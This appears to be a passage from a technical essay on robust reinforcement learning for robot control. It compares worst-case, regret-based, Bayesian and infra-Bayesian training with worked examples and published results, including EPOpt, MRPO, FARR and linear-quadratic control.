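| Action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reveals the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| R | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | No |

The hidden parameter here changes the rewards, whereas friction changes the transitions, but this difference only simplifies the arithmetic. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) handles hidden rewards by making the last reward part of the state.

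A memoryless policy receives the same observation at every step and cannot use past rewards, so its action probabilities are the same at all ten steps. Always choosing L earns 100 in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2. The policy's best guarantee comes from choosing L or R with equal probability, which earns an average of 5 per step in either environment, or 50 in total. Sometimes choosing C would lower this total, because C earns only 4 per step.

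A policy with memory can toss a coin to choose its first action, repeat that action if the reward is 10, and switch if it is 0. The first step earns 5 on average and the other nine earn 10 each, for an expected return of 95 in either environment. No non-oracle policy can guarantee a higher expected return, because if the two environments were equally likely, the first action could earn at most 5 on average, and each later step can earn at most 10. An oracle policy earns 100.

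Tossing a coin raises the worst-case return by 5 points. A policy that always opens with L earns 100 in environment 1 but only 90 in environment 2, so its worst-case return is 90. Randomising can raise the worst-case return because it is an expectation over the policy's own coin tosses as well as other chance events. In any single episode, the policy that tosses a coin still earns either 100 or 90.

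An engineer who cares only about the worst case therefore gains 45 points by using memory. A policy with memory does almost as well in the worst case when it is trained on average return instead. It starts with the action that suits the more likely environment, switches if that was the wrong choice, and never earns less than 90.

### An environment that can change during the episode

These gains depend on the environment staying fixed. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) separates assumptions about when the adversary must commit to its choice from assumptions about whether it moves before or after the agent. Both affect the best guarantee in the example.

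| Adversary | Memoryless policy | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes one environment for the episode | 50 | 95 |
| Chooses at every step, before the policy draws its action | 50 | 50 |
| Chooses at every step, after seeing the action | 40 | 40 |

An adversary that moves first at every step can set the parameter by a coin toss each time. L and R are then worth 5 each on average regardless of what happened before, so memory doesn't help. An adversary that moves second can make every L and every R pay nothing, which leaves C as the only action with a guaranteed reward. These two adversaries correspond to s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, respectively. Training a policy with memory against an adversary that can change everything at each step may therefore waste the memory, because the policy learns that the past doesn't help predict the future, which is wrong if the real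 parameter is fixed.

When the environment is fixed, one early mistake matters less in a longer episode. With 100 steps, the coin-tossing policy guarantees 995 out of a possible 1,000. For the general problem, Wang and colleagues construct a history-dependent policy that explores, learns the adversary's fixed choice, and approaches the best possible worst-case return as the discount factor approaches 1. But if a wrong L or R ended the episode, as a fall might, the best guarantee would be half of the oracle's return, however many steps were allowed.

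### When a wrong guess is expensive

Now suppose that L gives a reward of 10 in environment 1 and −200 in environment 2, R does the reverse, and C still gives 4. Choosing between L and R by coin toss at the first step, then playing the correct one for the other nine, gives an average return of −95 + 90 = −5. The policy with the best worst-case return always plays C, for a return of 40 in both environments. Memory doesn't help it, because C never reveals which environment it is in.

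If 99 per cent of training episodes take place in environment 1, a policy optimised for average return opens with L instead. In environment 1 it earns 100, and in environment 2 it loses 200 and then earns 90, for a return of −110. Its average return is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 110 = 97.9, more than twice what C earns. The policy infers its environment perfectly after one step, but in environment 2 it has already lost 200 by then.

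Whether the worst-case policy should explore depends on the penalty for a mistake and the number of steps left to make up for it. In a ten-step episode, tossing the coin guarantees a higher expected return than always playing C if the penalty for a wrong guess is below 110. If the penalty is 200, it does so only if the episode has at least 18 steps. At 18 steps, the expected return is 75 with the coin toss and 72 with always playing C, but half of the coin-toss episodes end with a return of −30.

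The disagreement also depends on the training distribution. Let w be the probability of environment 1. Opening with L gives an average return of 100w − 110(1 − w) = 210w − 110, which exceeds the 40 from playing C throughout only if w is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). If the two environments are equally likely, plain domain randomisation would therefore lead to the worst-case policy of playing C throughout, without any adversary.

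### The least favourable prior

This agreement follows from a general theorem. A prior is a belief held before the first step, and a policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior if it has the highest average return under it. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

max over π of min over p of η(π|p) = min over β of max over π of E[η(π|p)],

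where β is a prior over the environments and the expectation is over p drawn from β. The left side is the best achievable worst-case return. The right side is the Bayes-optimal return under the least favourable prior, the one that makes this return as low as possible.

The proof uses a game in which an engineer chooses a policy and an adversary chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over environments. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies that use the history, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a probability distribution over them. The expected return is linear in the probabilities of each distribution, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the optimal expected return is the same whichever player chooses first.

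In the original example, the Bayes-optimal policy first takes the more likely environment's action and earns 90 + 10 × max(w, 1 − w) on average. The minimum is 95, at w = 1/2, which equals the best guaranteed return. When a wrong guess carries a penalty of 200, the Bayes-optimal return is 40 for every w between 2/7 and 5/7. The uniform prior is therefore least favourable in both versions, though in the second so is every other prior in that range.

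The theorem requires a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function, a fixed finite horizon, and policies that may randomise and use their full history. A robot's mass and friction vary continuously, and Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether the result extends to infinite families of priors. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the version for regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of an oracle's. The extension allows continuous states and actions if the parameter set is compact (such as a range of masses that includes its endpoints) and regret is bounded and varies continuously with the parameter. The same proof would work for return under the same conditions. Continuity may fail in a deterministic simulator, where a tiny drop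 in friction can make a walking robot fall.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves a counterpart of the theorem for slot machines whose odds vary over time, with a prior over whole sequences of odds. In the ten-step example, under the least favourable prior, a coin toss picks the environment at every step. The agent then can't use the history to predict the next environment, and the Bayes-optimal return is 50, the same as the guaranteed return against an adversary that moves first.

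### Why the right prior is not enough

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training a recurrent policy on the least favourable prior may not make it robust, because a policy can be Bayes-optimal for that prior without having the best worst-case return. Under the uniform prior in the original example, always opening with L and tossing a coin both average 95, but always opening with L guarantees only 90.

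The gap can be much larger. Suppose that a wrong guess again pays 0, but R now pays only 8 in environment 2. No policy can earn more than 80 there. A policy that opens with R and switches if it earns nothing gets 80 in environment 2 and 90 in environment 1, so the best worst-case return is 80. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on environment 2, and always playing R is Bayes-optimal for it. But that policy earns nothing in environment 1, and this failure would go unnoticed in training on this prior because environment 1 would never come up.

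Kleine Buening and colleagues focus on regret partly because an adversary that minimises return can pick an environment with little reward to earn. When regret is the measure, an environment is no longer the worst case just because even an oracle does badly in it. In the modified example, opening with R gives a regret of 10 in environment 1, and opening with L gives a regret of 8 in environment 2. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret therefore opens with L with probability 5/9 and with R otherwise, and the least favourable prior still gives weight to both environments.

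A robust policy may also have to mix policies that are not optimal in any environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two environments and four actions. Tossing a coin between the two actions that are each best in one environment guarantees 0.5, while tossing a coin between the other two, which are best in neither, guarantees 0.75. Solving each environment separately and combining the solutions would miss the better pair. Brice and colleagues also prove that with n environments, it is enough to choose at random among at most n deterministic policies, provided each policy can use its history.

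The theorem does not hold in general for memoryless policies. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that a policy that picks among memoryless policies at random may not itself be memoryless, because it has to remember which one it picked. The formal link between worst-case and average training is therefore strongest for policies with memory, which the inference school favours.

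Kleine Buening and colleagues searched for the prior and the policy together. For problems with 16 possible MDPs, this produced a policy with much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. They also tested an infinite family of MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, alternating small updates to a history-dependent policy and to the prior. The policy trained this way was the most robust overall across six test priors, although the theorem does not guarantee a solution in this setting. The least favourable prior need not be uniform, since with two slot machines and a discount factor of 0.9 it gave slightly more weight than a uniform prior to very high and very low odds.

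### How hard it is to compute the best policy

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) credits Lauren Steimle and others with showing that, even with complete models of all the environments, computing the history-dependent policy that exactly maximises the average return is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

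Optimising for the worst case does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Brice and colleagues prove that for a finite set of environments and a fixed number of steps, deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given return is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single partially observable environment. Their exact solver handled only small problems. The largest had 574 states and 35 possible environments, and took 13 minutes for an episode of five steps. The longest episode they solved had seven steps, with 32 states and two environments, whereas simulated robots often run for hundreds of steps.

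Restricting the policy's memory can make worst-case planning harder or easier. Bovy and colleagues consider policies that see only the current observation and the time step. Finding the best such policy for a single partially observable environment is NP-complete. Finding the policy that does best in the worst of several environments is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose difficulty lies between NP and PSPACE. The added difficulty comes from randomisation, because these policies cannot coordinate their random choices at different steps.

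More memory can remove this difficulty. In problems where the observations reveal nothing, the complexity drops back to NP-complete once the policy has at least as many memory states as there are environments, because it can then store which of the n deterministic policies it drew at the start. However, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges show in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) that a policy certain to reach a goal in every environment may need memory exponential in the number of environments. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Raskin and Sankur give cases with two environments where a policy with unlimited memory does better in both than any policy with finite memory.

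Kwon and colleagues note that with M equally likely environments, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the best history-dependent policy's average return. This modest guarantee holds when rewards are never negative, since the engineer can use the optimal policy for the environment with the highest achievable return. In the original ten-step example, the memoryless policy earns 50 of 95, or 53 per cent, close to the bound of one half. With a penalty of 200, rewards can be negative, so the bound no longer applies.

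### How many episodes learning takes

When the environments' dynamics are unknown, learning can also require an enormous number of episodes. Kwon and colleagues construct problems with S states, A actions and M environments in which learning a policy within ε of the best average return takes on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one of the environments. Trying any other sequence gives no information about which to try next. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 environments, (SA/M)^M is 10²⁰.

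The exponent is the number of environments, M, so the bound is less restrictive when there are only a few. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) treats M as a constant and assumes episodes of more than 2M steps. The number of episodes needed also becomes polynomial if the learner finds out after each episode which environment it was in. Kwon and colleagues prove this without requiring the environments to differ by any minimum amount. Training in simulation can reveal the environment's identity because the parameters drawn for each episode are known. The result therefore gives some theoretical support to methods that use the true parameters in training, although it covers only finite problems and assumes that a planner can find good policies for the learned models.

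Without such labels, the environments must behave differently enough for the learner to tell them apart. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues assume that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two environments differ by at least δ in total variation distance. They show that efficient learning requires episodes of roughly log(M/ε)/δ² steps, and that slightly longer episodes are enough. After that many steps, the learner can identify the environment from the history with an error probability of about ε.

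Their bound on the error after W steps is M exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2). For 100 environments and an error of at most 1 per cent, this requires about 75 steps if δ = 0.5 and about 1,840 if δ = 0.1, so when the difference between environments is five times smaller, the bound requires about 25 times as many steps. The bound is for the least informative case, so a policy may need far fewer steps in practice. The ten-step example doesn't satisfy the assumption, since C has the same effect in both environments. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, in which the environments only have to differ under an optimal policy, but learning then requires a known policy that explores well enough to tell them apart.

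Planning remains NP-hard even when the environments are well separated. The planning algorithm in the same work enumerates every possible history until the environment is almost certain, then follows the optimal policy for the most likely environment. Its running time grows as (SA)^(2 log(M/ε)/δ²). Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do much better in general.

These limits apply to solving every problem in a class, and robot tasks may be much easier. But they rule out a general guarantee that a recurrent network will find the Bayes-optimal policy within a reasonable training budget.

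### Infra-Bayesian agents: a set of beliefs

An engineer may know something about the probabilities without being able to name a single prior. In the version with a penalty of 200, suppose the engineer knows only that environment 1 has a probability of at least 0.9. Opening with L then averages at least 210 × 0.9 − 110 = 79, which is better than always playing C. If the lower limit were 0.7, opening with L would guarantee an average of only 37, and always playing C would be better. This rule judges each policy by its lowest average return across the allowed priors. It becomes ordinary average-return training if only one prior is allowed, and worst-case training if every prior is allowed.

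Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020, develops this idea into a theory of learning. It distinguishes uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for choosing probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working reinforcement learning agents based on the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026).

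Each member of such an agent's set of beliefs consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. Under that member, a policy's value is λE_μ[f] + b, where f is the return. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest.

After an observation, the agent keeps the part of each μ that agrees with what happened. It adds to b the return that that member of the set had assigned to the possibilities now ruled out, then rescales the whole set. Ordinary Bayesian updating would discard those possibilities. A worst-case agent that discarded them could abandon a plan halfway through, because the plan was best only when every possible outcome was counted. With one belief in the set, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule, and in tests on standard two-armed bandits, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

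In another test, the first of two slot machines paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. It ignored its experience, as it should against an adversary that can change the environment at will. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

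The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's policy. The agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and it chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. This dependence on the policy poses a different difficulty from a hidden parameter that stays fixed whatever the policy does.

The test closest to the ten-step example had two machines that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 machine also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to the order of the machines but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents below always chose the machine with the higher expected reward. Regret is the shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for the true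 world.

| Risky worlds in the test | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian agent with the correct prior and did far better than the one that wrongly assumed risky worlds were rare. But its caution led to high regret in safe worlds. Judging from the figures, each run had 100 pulls, so always choosing the worse machine in a safe world would give a regret of 40. The agent's median regret was 39.6, so it gave up almost everything it could have gained.

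The figures also imply that each pull of the better machine in a risky world had a 1 per cent chance of the large loss. A Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world above 4 per cent would therefore avoid that machine too, once it had identified it. The experiment shows the harm done by a badly wrong prior, but a moderately cautious one might have prevented most of it.

These agents are still far from controlling a robot. They handle only problems in which the state does not change, with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps, continuous states and neural networks to future work.

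## What worst-case training costs on average, and who chooses the set

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up almost all the reward it could have earned. Critics of worst-case training expect it to make robots similarly overcautious. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes that the environment works against the agent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

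Some of this caution can be removed without lowering the worst-case return. Abate and colleagues describe a robust MDP with two states, of which only the second earns a reward. In the first state, one action leads to the second with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action ever reaches the reward, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and the max-min objective ranks them equally. But the second action is better at every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.25, with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking it returns 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first action. Abate and colleagues therefore look among the policies with the best worst-case return for one that no other policy can beat anywhere in the set without doing worse somewhere else. They prove that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and they find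 it with little more computation than robust value iteration.

Their method only breaks ties. In the CVaR example near the start, policy B's worst-case return was 1,200 points higher than policy A's, and its average was 500 points lower. An engineer who picks B has accepted the lower average, so that alone is not an objection. The objection is stronger if training lowers the average more than is necessary to achieve the worst-case return, or if the worst environment in the set is one the robot will never encounter.

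### What EPOpt and MRPO cost on three robots

Jiang and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two methods that favour bad environments, MRPO and their own version of EPOpt. Their EPOpt trains only on the worst tenth. All three methods used PPO, drew 100 environments per iteration and ran one episode in each. Body density ranged from 750 to 1,250 for every robot. Friction ranged from 0.2 to 2.5 for the Walker (a two-legged walking robot), from 0.5 to 1.1 for the Hopper and from 0.2 to 2.25 for the HalfCheetah. The figures below are means over four random seeds, with the reported spread.

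| | Walker: average | Walker: worst 10% | Hopper: average | Hopper: worst 10% | HalfCheetah: average | HalfCheetah: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2,305 ± 17 | 1,705 ± 235 | 2,250 ± 80 | 1,254 ± 349 | 2,970 ± 30 | 1,883 ± 104 |
| EPOpt-style | 1,213 ± 386 | 1,069 ± 371 | 1,903 ± 49 | 1,440 ± 244 | 1,810 ± 41 | 1,279 ± 216 |
| MRPO | 2,065 ± 106 | 1,878 ± 83 | 2,257 ± 424 | 2,048 ± 247 | 2,537 ± 98 | 2,167 ± 70 |

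EPOpt-style training is designed to maximise the worst-10% return. If the optimisation had succeeded, no other policy with the same network could have scored higher on that measure. But the domain-randomised policy scored 636 points higher on the Walker and 605 higher on the HalfCheetah. On both robots, its worst-10% return was even higher than the EPOpt-style policy's average return. The optimisation must therefore have stopped well short of the best policy. Caution cannot explain these results, because a cautious policy should at least do well in bad environments.

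On the Hopper, the EPOpt-style policy's worst-10% return was 186 points higher than that of domain randomisation, and its average return was 347 points lower. This matches the trade-off that critics describe, although the worst-10% gain is smaller than the spread between seeds. EPOpt-style training also had the higher worst-10% return on the single and double pendulums, but the lower one on the cartpole. On the double pendulum, its worst-10% return was 5,450 against 1,355, and its average was higher too.

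A likely cause of the failures is that each update used only about ten of 100 episodes, all of them bad. Rajeswaran and colleagues avoided instability by first training normally on all episodes. Jiang and colleagues describe their version as training purely on the worst tenth, so it may have lacked that initial phase. A poor choice of α is a less likely cause, since they picked 10 per cent because it performed close to the best across their tasks.

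MRPO gave up much less average return. Compared with domain randomisation, its average return on the Walker was 10 per cent lower and its worst-10% return was 10 per cent higher. On the HalfCheetah, both differences were 15 per cent. On the Hopper, its worst-10% return was 63 per cent higher and its average was no lower, though the average varied widely between seeds. The Walker result is the least certain, because the gain of 173 points is smaller than the spread of the domain-randomised policy's score.

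### How α and κ move the balance

Rajeswaran and colleagues found a better trade-off for EPOpt in their own Hopper experiments than Jiang and colleagues did. They trained policies with different values of α and everything else the same, then tested each policy on a grid of masses, frictions and other parameters. At α = 1, EPOpt is plain domain randomisation. The last row shows results for a policy trained in a single environment with the mean parameters.

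| α | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 | 984 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |
| Single environment | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean return by 5 per cent and more than doubles the tenth percentile. The fifth percentile rises much less, so the robust policy still does badly in a few environments, which the tenth percentile alone would not show. Halving α to 0.05 lowers the mean by a further 174 points, raises the fifth percentile by only 44, and leaves just 12 episodes for each update. The effect of α isn't smooth, since α = 0.5 gives worse results than α = 1 in every column. Randomising at all nearly doubles the mean, and the differences between values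 of α are small beside that gain.

In MRPO, κ has a similar role, and raising it gradually gave the Hopper a better average and a better worst-10% return than any fixed value tested. EPOpt also trains for the average first and for the worst cases later. The rising schedule's success suggests that a large κ from the start lowers the average partly by hindering early learning. If so, some of the apparent conflict between average and worst-case return comes from the training procedure, and a better procedure can remove it.

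But a rising schedule does not always prevent worst-case training from lowering the average return. MRPO used one in practice and still had a lower average return than domain randomisation on Walker and HalfCheetah.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A badly chosen uncertainty set can make even a perfectly optimised policy useless. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without knowing which, and loses points if it tries and fails. One cabinet is locked, and in practice nobody will put the bowl there. If the uncertainty set includes the locked cabinet anyway, the policy with the best worst-case return never looks for the bowl.

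A set that is too wide can also make a policy reckless. In the walking-robot example, the nominal fall probability was 0.1 when moving fast and 0.05 when moving slowly, and the robust backup selected moving slowly. Suppose the engineer instead allows every distribution within a KL divergence δ of the nominal one. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst possible next state. In this example, the threshold is log 20, or about 3. A fall is then certain at either speed in the worst case, so moving fast is worth 1, moving slowly is worth 0, and the robust backup selects moving fast.

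Beyond this threshold, the policy depends only on the rewards and on which next states are possible. The estimated probabilities no longer affect it, so an engineer who has carefully measured how often the robot falls gets no benefit from the measurements.

If the set is too narrow, the worst-case guarantee does not cover the environment the robot meets. Jiang and colleagues tested their policies on lower frictions than in training, down to 0.05 for the Walker and HalfCheetah, and on densities down to 1. All the policies got worse as friction fell, while density mattered less. MRPO kept a high return over a wider region than domain randomisation or EPOpt-style training, but it had no guarantee outside the training range.

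An engineer may also leave a parameter out of the set. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained an EPOpt policy with torso mass fixed at 6 while friction, damping and inertia varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied in training. Robustness to one kind of error can therefore extend to another, but an engineer can't rely on this without testing it.

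### Regret: comparing each environment with what is possible there

Changing the objective to minimax regret is one way to keep difficult environments in the set without letting them determine everything. Under this objective, the best policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret over the set, where regret is the shortfall from an oracle's return.

Suppose the set contains a rough floor and an icy one on which even an oracle can hardly move. The returns below are invented.

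| | Icy floor | Rough floor | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100 | 3,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Shuffling policy | 100 | 500 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Hopping policy | 60 | 2,900 | 60 | 100 |

The max-min objective selects shuffling, which scores 40 points more than hopping on the ice but 2,400 fewer on the rough floor. Minimax regret selects hopping, and so does maximising the average return unless the probability of ice is above 98 per cent. If every policy had a return of 0 on the icy floor, regret there would always be 0 and the icy floor would not affect the minimax-regret choice.

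Regret measures only the shortfall, so minimising it doesn't keep the return above any particular level. If a return below 80 meant the robot had broken a leg, the hopping policy would be a bad choice. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) nevertheless recommends the objective for safety-critical fields such as medicine, where regulators examine a policy before anyone uses it and care about the worst shortfall.

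Computing regret also requires the best achievable return in every environment, which for a robot means training a separate policy in each or estimating that return. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that even with known models, finding the deterministic memoryless policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a finite set of MDPs is NP-hard.

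Lutz and colleagues then ask how much regret falls if the engineer can prepare several such policies and choose one when the environment becomes known, shortly before deployment. On all their planning benchmarks, adding a second policy gave the largest improvement, often reducing the regret to nearly zero. Much of the regret must therefore come from using one memoryless policy for every environment. Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because a single one could identify the environment and switch its behaviour, in effect containing many policies. Advocates of task inference want such a policy, but it has to identify the environment during the episode and may lose reward before it succeeds.

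The reward lost in this way is a problem for regret as a training objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The best policy is to guess at random, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze. The set also contains ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth 0.9 and regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn there, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

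Their remedy is to solve the problem in stages. After the first stage, they fix the policy's behaviour for every history possible in the high-regret environments. They then minimise the worst regret over the remaining environments, changing only what the policy does after other histories, and repeat until they have covered the whole set. Each stage preserves the earlier guarantee and cannot increase the worst regret over the remaining environments. The difficulty could easily arise with hidden friction, since a robot that must make its first push before it has felt the floor will have some regret that no training can remove.

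### Feasible Adversarial Robust RL

Lanier and colleagues keep the worst-case objective but try to automatically remove environments where no policy can do well. The engineer chooses a return λ, and an environment is feasible if some policy can earn at least λ in it. An adversary picks environments to lower the policy's return, but it receives a penalty for every infeasible one. If the penalty exceeds any return the policy could earn, the adversary always does better with a feasible environment. They prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game in which only feasible environments are allowed.

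Their method, FARR, builds up a collection of policies and a collection of environments. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Train a new policy against the adversary's current mixture of environments.
2. Draw new environments at random, three at a time in the experiments, and train a separate policy in each to estimate the best achievable return.
3. Run every policy in every environment and record the returns, with the penalty in place of the return wherever the environment is infeasible.
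4. Solve the resulting table as a game, which gives a new mixture of environments and a new mixture of policies.

At deployment, the robot draws one policy from the final mixture at the start of each episode.

The clearest results come from Lava World, a 25-cell grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent has to find a hidden goal within 20 steps and loses 1 point for each step before it does. If it enters the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible. Under ordinary max-min training, the adversary learned to put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately because searching the platform first would lose more points. Domain randomisation led to the same behaviour because most possible goals are in the lava. Regret training did better, but FARR had the best worst-case return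 over the feasible goals.

Lanier and colleagues also tested the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker robots with random horizontal forces on the torso. The simulator drew a new force at every step from a distribution whose two parameters the adversary chose. The policies had LSTMs, so this was worst-case training with memory, the least common combination of objective and policy class. The feasibility thresholds were −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for the HalfCheetah and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two robots. Under max-min training, the adversary consistently chose forces too strong for any policy, and the robots failed to learn. FARR had the strongest worst-case results over the feasible sets, while domain randomisation and regret training were competitive only at some thresholds, such as 600 on the Hopper.

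The comparison favours FARR, because only FARR received the λ that defined the test set. But FARR has the same max-min objective with a smaller set, so the comparison does show that a max-min policy can fail because of the set and not the objective. The engineer still has to choose λ. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting it to the lowest return that an optimal policy would get in any environment the robot will face, which may be easier to judge than a range for each of twenty parameters. The feasibility estimate can also be wrong. If the separate policy in step 2 fails to learn in a difficult but solvable environment, FARR drops that environment, and the final policy may be unprepared for it.

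FARR also takes a long time to run, about 72 hours for each robot experiment. To check the feasible sets, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies at each of 121 parameter combinations per robot. Such a grid would be impractical with many parameters, and FARR's own random search for bad environments might be too.

### When data determine the set: linear-quadratic control

An engineer who can experiment on the real system can let the data determine the set. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed how quickly different methods improve as the data grow. The system evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where x is the state, u the control and w random noise. The cost is a quadratic function of the state and control, and the controller is linear and memoryless. After N experiments, least squares gives an estimate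 of the unknown matrices A and B and an ellipsoid around it that contains the true values with high probability. The three methods use these results differently:

- **Certainty equivalence** treats the estimate as correct and optimises for it.
- **Domain randomisation** minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid.
- **Robust control** minimises the largest gap between the controller's cost and the best possible cost over the ellipsoid. This is minimax regret, which Fujinami and colleagues use in place of the usual worst-case cost because it simplifies the analysis.

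For large N, and ignoring constant factors, their bounds on the excess cost in the true system are

tr(HF⁻¹)/N for certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, and d‖HF⁻¹‖/N for robust control.

F, the Fisher information, measures how much an experiment reveals about the unknown parameters. H measures how much errors in those parameters raise the cost, and d is the number of parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of all directions in which the estimate could be wrong, while the bound for robust control counts every direction as if it were the worst. With four independent directions that contribute 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace bound is proportional to 13 and the robust control bound to 40. Earlier work had shown that no method can achieve a better rate than tr(HF⁻¹)/N, so domain randomisation is optimal in this sense. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control is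 slower, but they have not proved a lower bound, so the question remains open.

Robust control has the advantage when data are scarce. In one of their examples, x is a single number, the true system is xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, and the engineer estimates the first coefficient as 1.01. Because the objective penalises control heavily, the best controller for the estimate is weak, uₜ = −0.0424xₜ. In the true system it leaves a coefficient of 1.0076, so x grows without limit. Robust control over any set between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true value must pick a controller that stabilises the true system, because the gap would otherwise be infinite. In theory, robust control can therefore work with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence in many systems. The theory gives domain randomisation no such advantage, but in a simulation with three state variables and 500 random seeds, both robust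 control and domain randomisation stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, domain randomisation overtook robust control.

For neural policies, these results support the general idea that protecting against the worst case is most valuable when the engineer knows little, and may reduce performance by more than it is worth once good measurements are available. They don't show that domain randomisation is safe. In the linear problem, an unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails on any group of systems with positive probability also has an infinite average cost. Minimising the average therefore rules out almost the same failures as minimising the worst case. In a robot simulation, however, a fall usually loses a finite number of points. A Hopper policy that scores 0 instead of 3,000 in 1 per cent of environments loses only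 30 points on average, and training may still favour that policy if it hops faster elsewhere.

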